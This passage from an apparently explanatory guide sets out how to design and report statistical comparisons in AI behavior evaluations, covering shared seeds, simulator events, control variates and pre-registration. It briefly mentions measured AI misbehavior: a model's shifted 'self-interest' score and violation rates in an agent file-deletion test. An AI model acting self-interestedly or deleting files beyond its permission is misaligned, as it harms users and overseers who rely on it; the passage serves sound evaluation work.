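An overall score could also have hidden the change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, the model trained only on harmful answers scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

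Kaplan's main experiments tested chat answers, not agent runs. The preliminary run included some tasks with scripted tools, but it was so small that it could detect only large shifts. The figures for noise and precision therefore may not hold for agents that work through many steps.

### Choosing the design

For a comparison like the file-deletion test, the evaluator can decide in this order:

1. Run both versions on the same scenarios with the same judge, in the same period. If the model is available only through an online service and the tools are live, this may be all that the evaluator can share.
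2. Share the simulated world's events if the simulator already supports it. If it doesn't, first estimate how much of the within-scenario noise the world causes, as Sakib did. A tenth rarely justifies rebuilding a simulator for one test, but a third may if the developer will reuse it.
3. Share token draws if the evaluator controls both samplers and the models have a common vocabulary. The benefit is most likely when the update is small or the decision comes early in the run. The null test should show clearly fewer disagreements between same-seed runs before the evaluator pays for reproducible serving.
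4. Build a control variate if the arms can't share an important source of luck, as when the old runs come from an archive. At a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, it saves only 9% of runs. A control based on an automatic judge is worthwhile mainly when human labels cost much more than runs.
5. Spend the remaining budget on more scenarios if they are available, and on repeats if they aren't.

Before the final runs, the evaluator should write down the scenarios, the number of repeats, the definition of a violation, the judge, the temperature and reasoning settings, and the treatment of runs that crash or time out. The plan should also name the main statistical test and the smallest increase that would matter. By then, the evaluator must also have fixed any value function or control variate and the event names, which Buffalo and colleagues regard as a modeling choice.

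The report should give both violation rates, the difference with its interval, and the numbers of scenarios and runs. It should also include the null test, the measured within-scenario correlation and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. If the result isn't significant, the report should state how large a change remains possible. The evaluator should keep every transcript. Kaplan kept every reply, which made it possible to rescore the main experiments later with a second judge that graded answers from 1 to 7.
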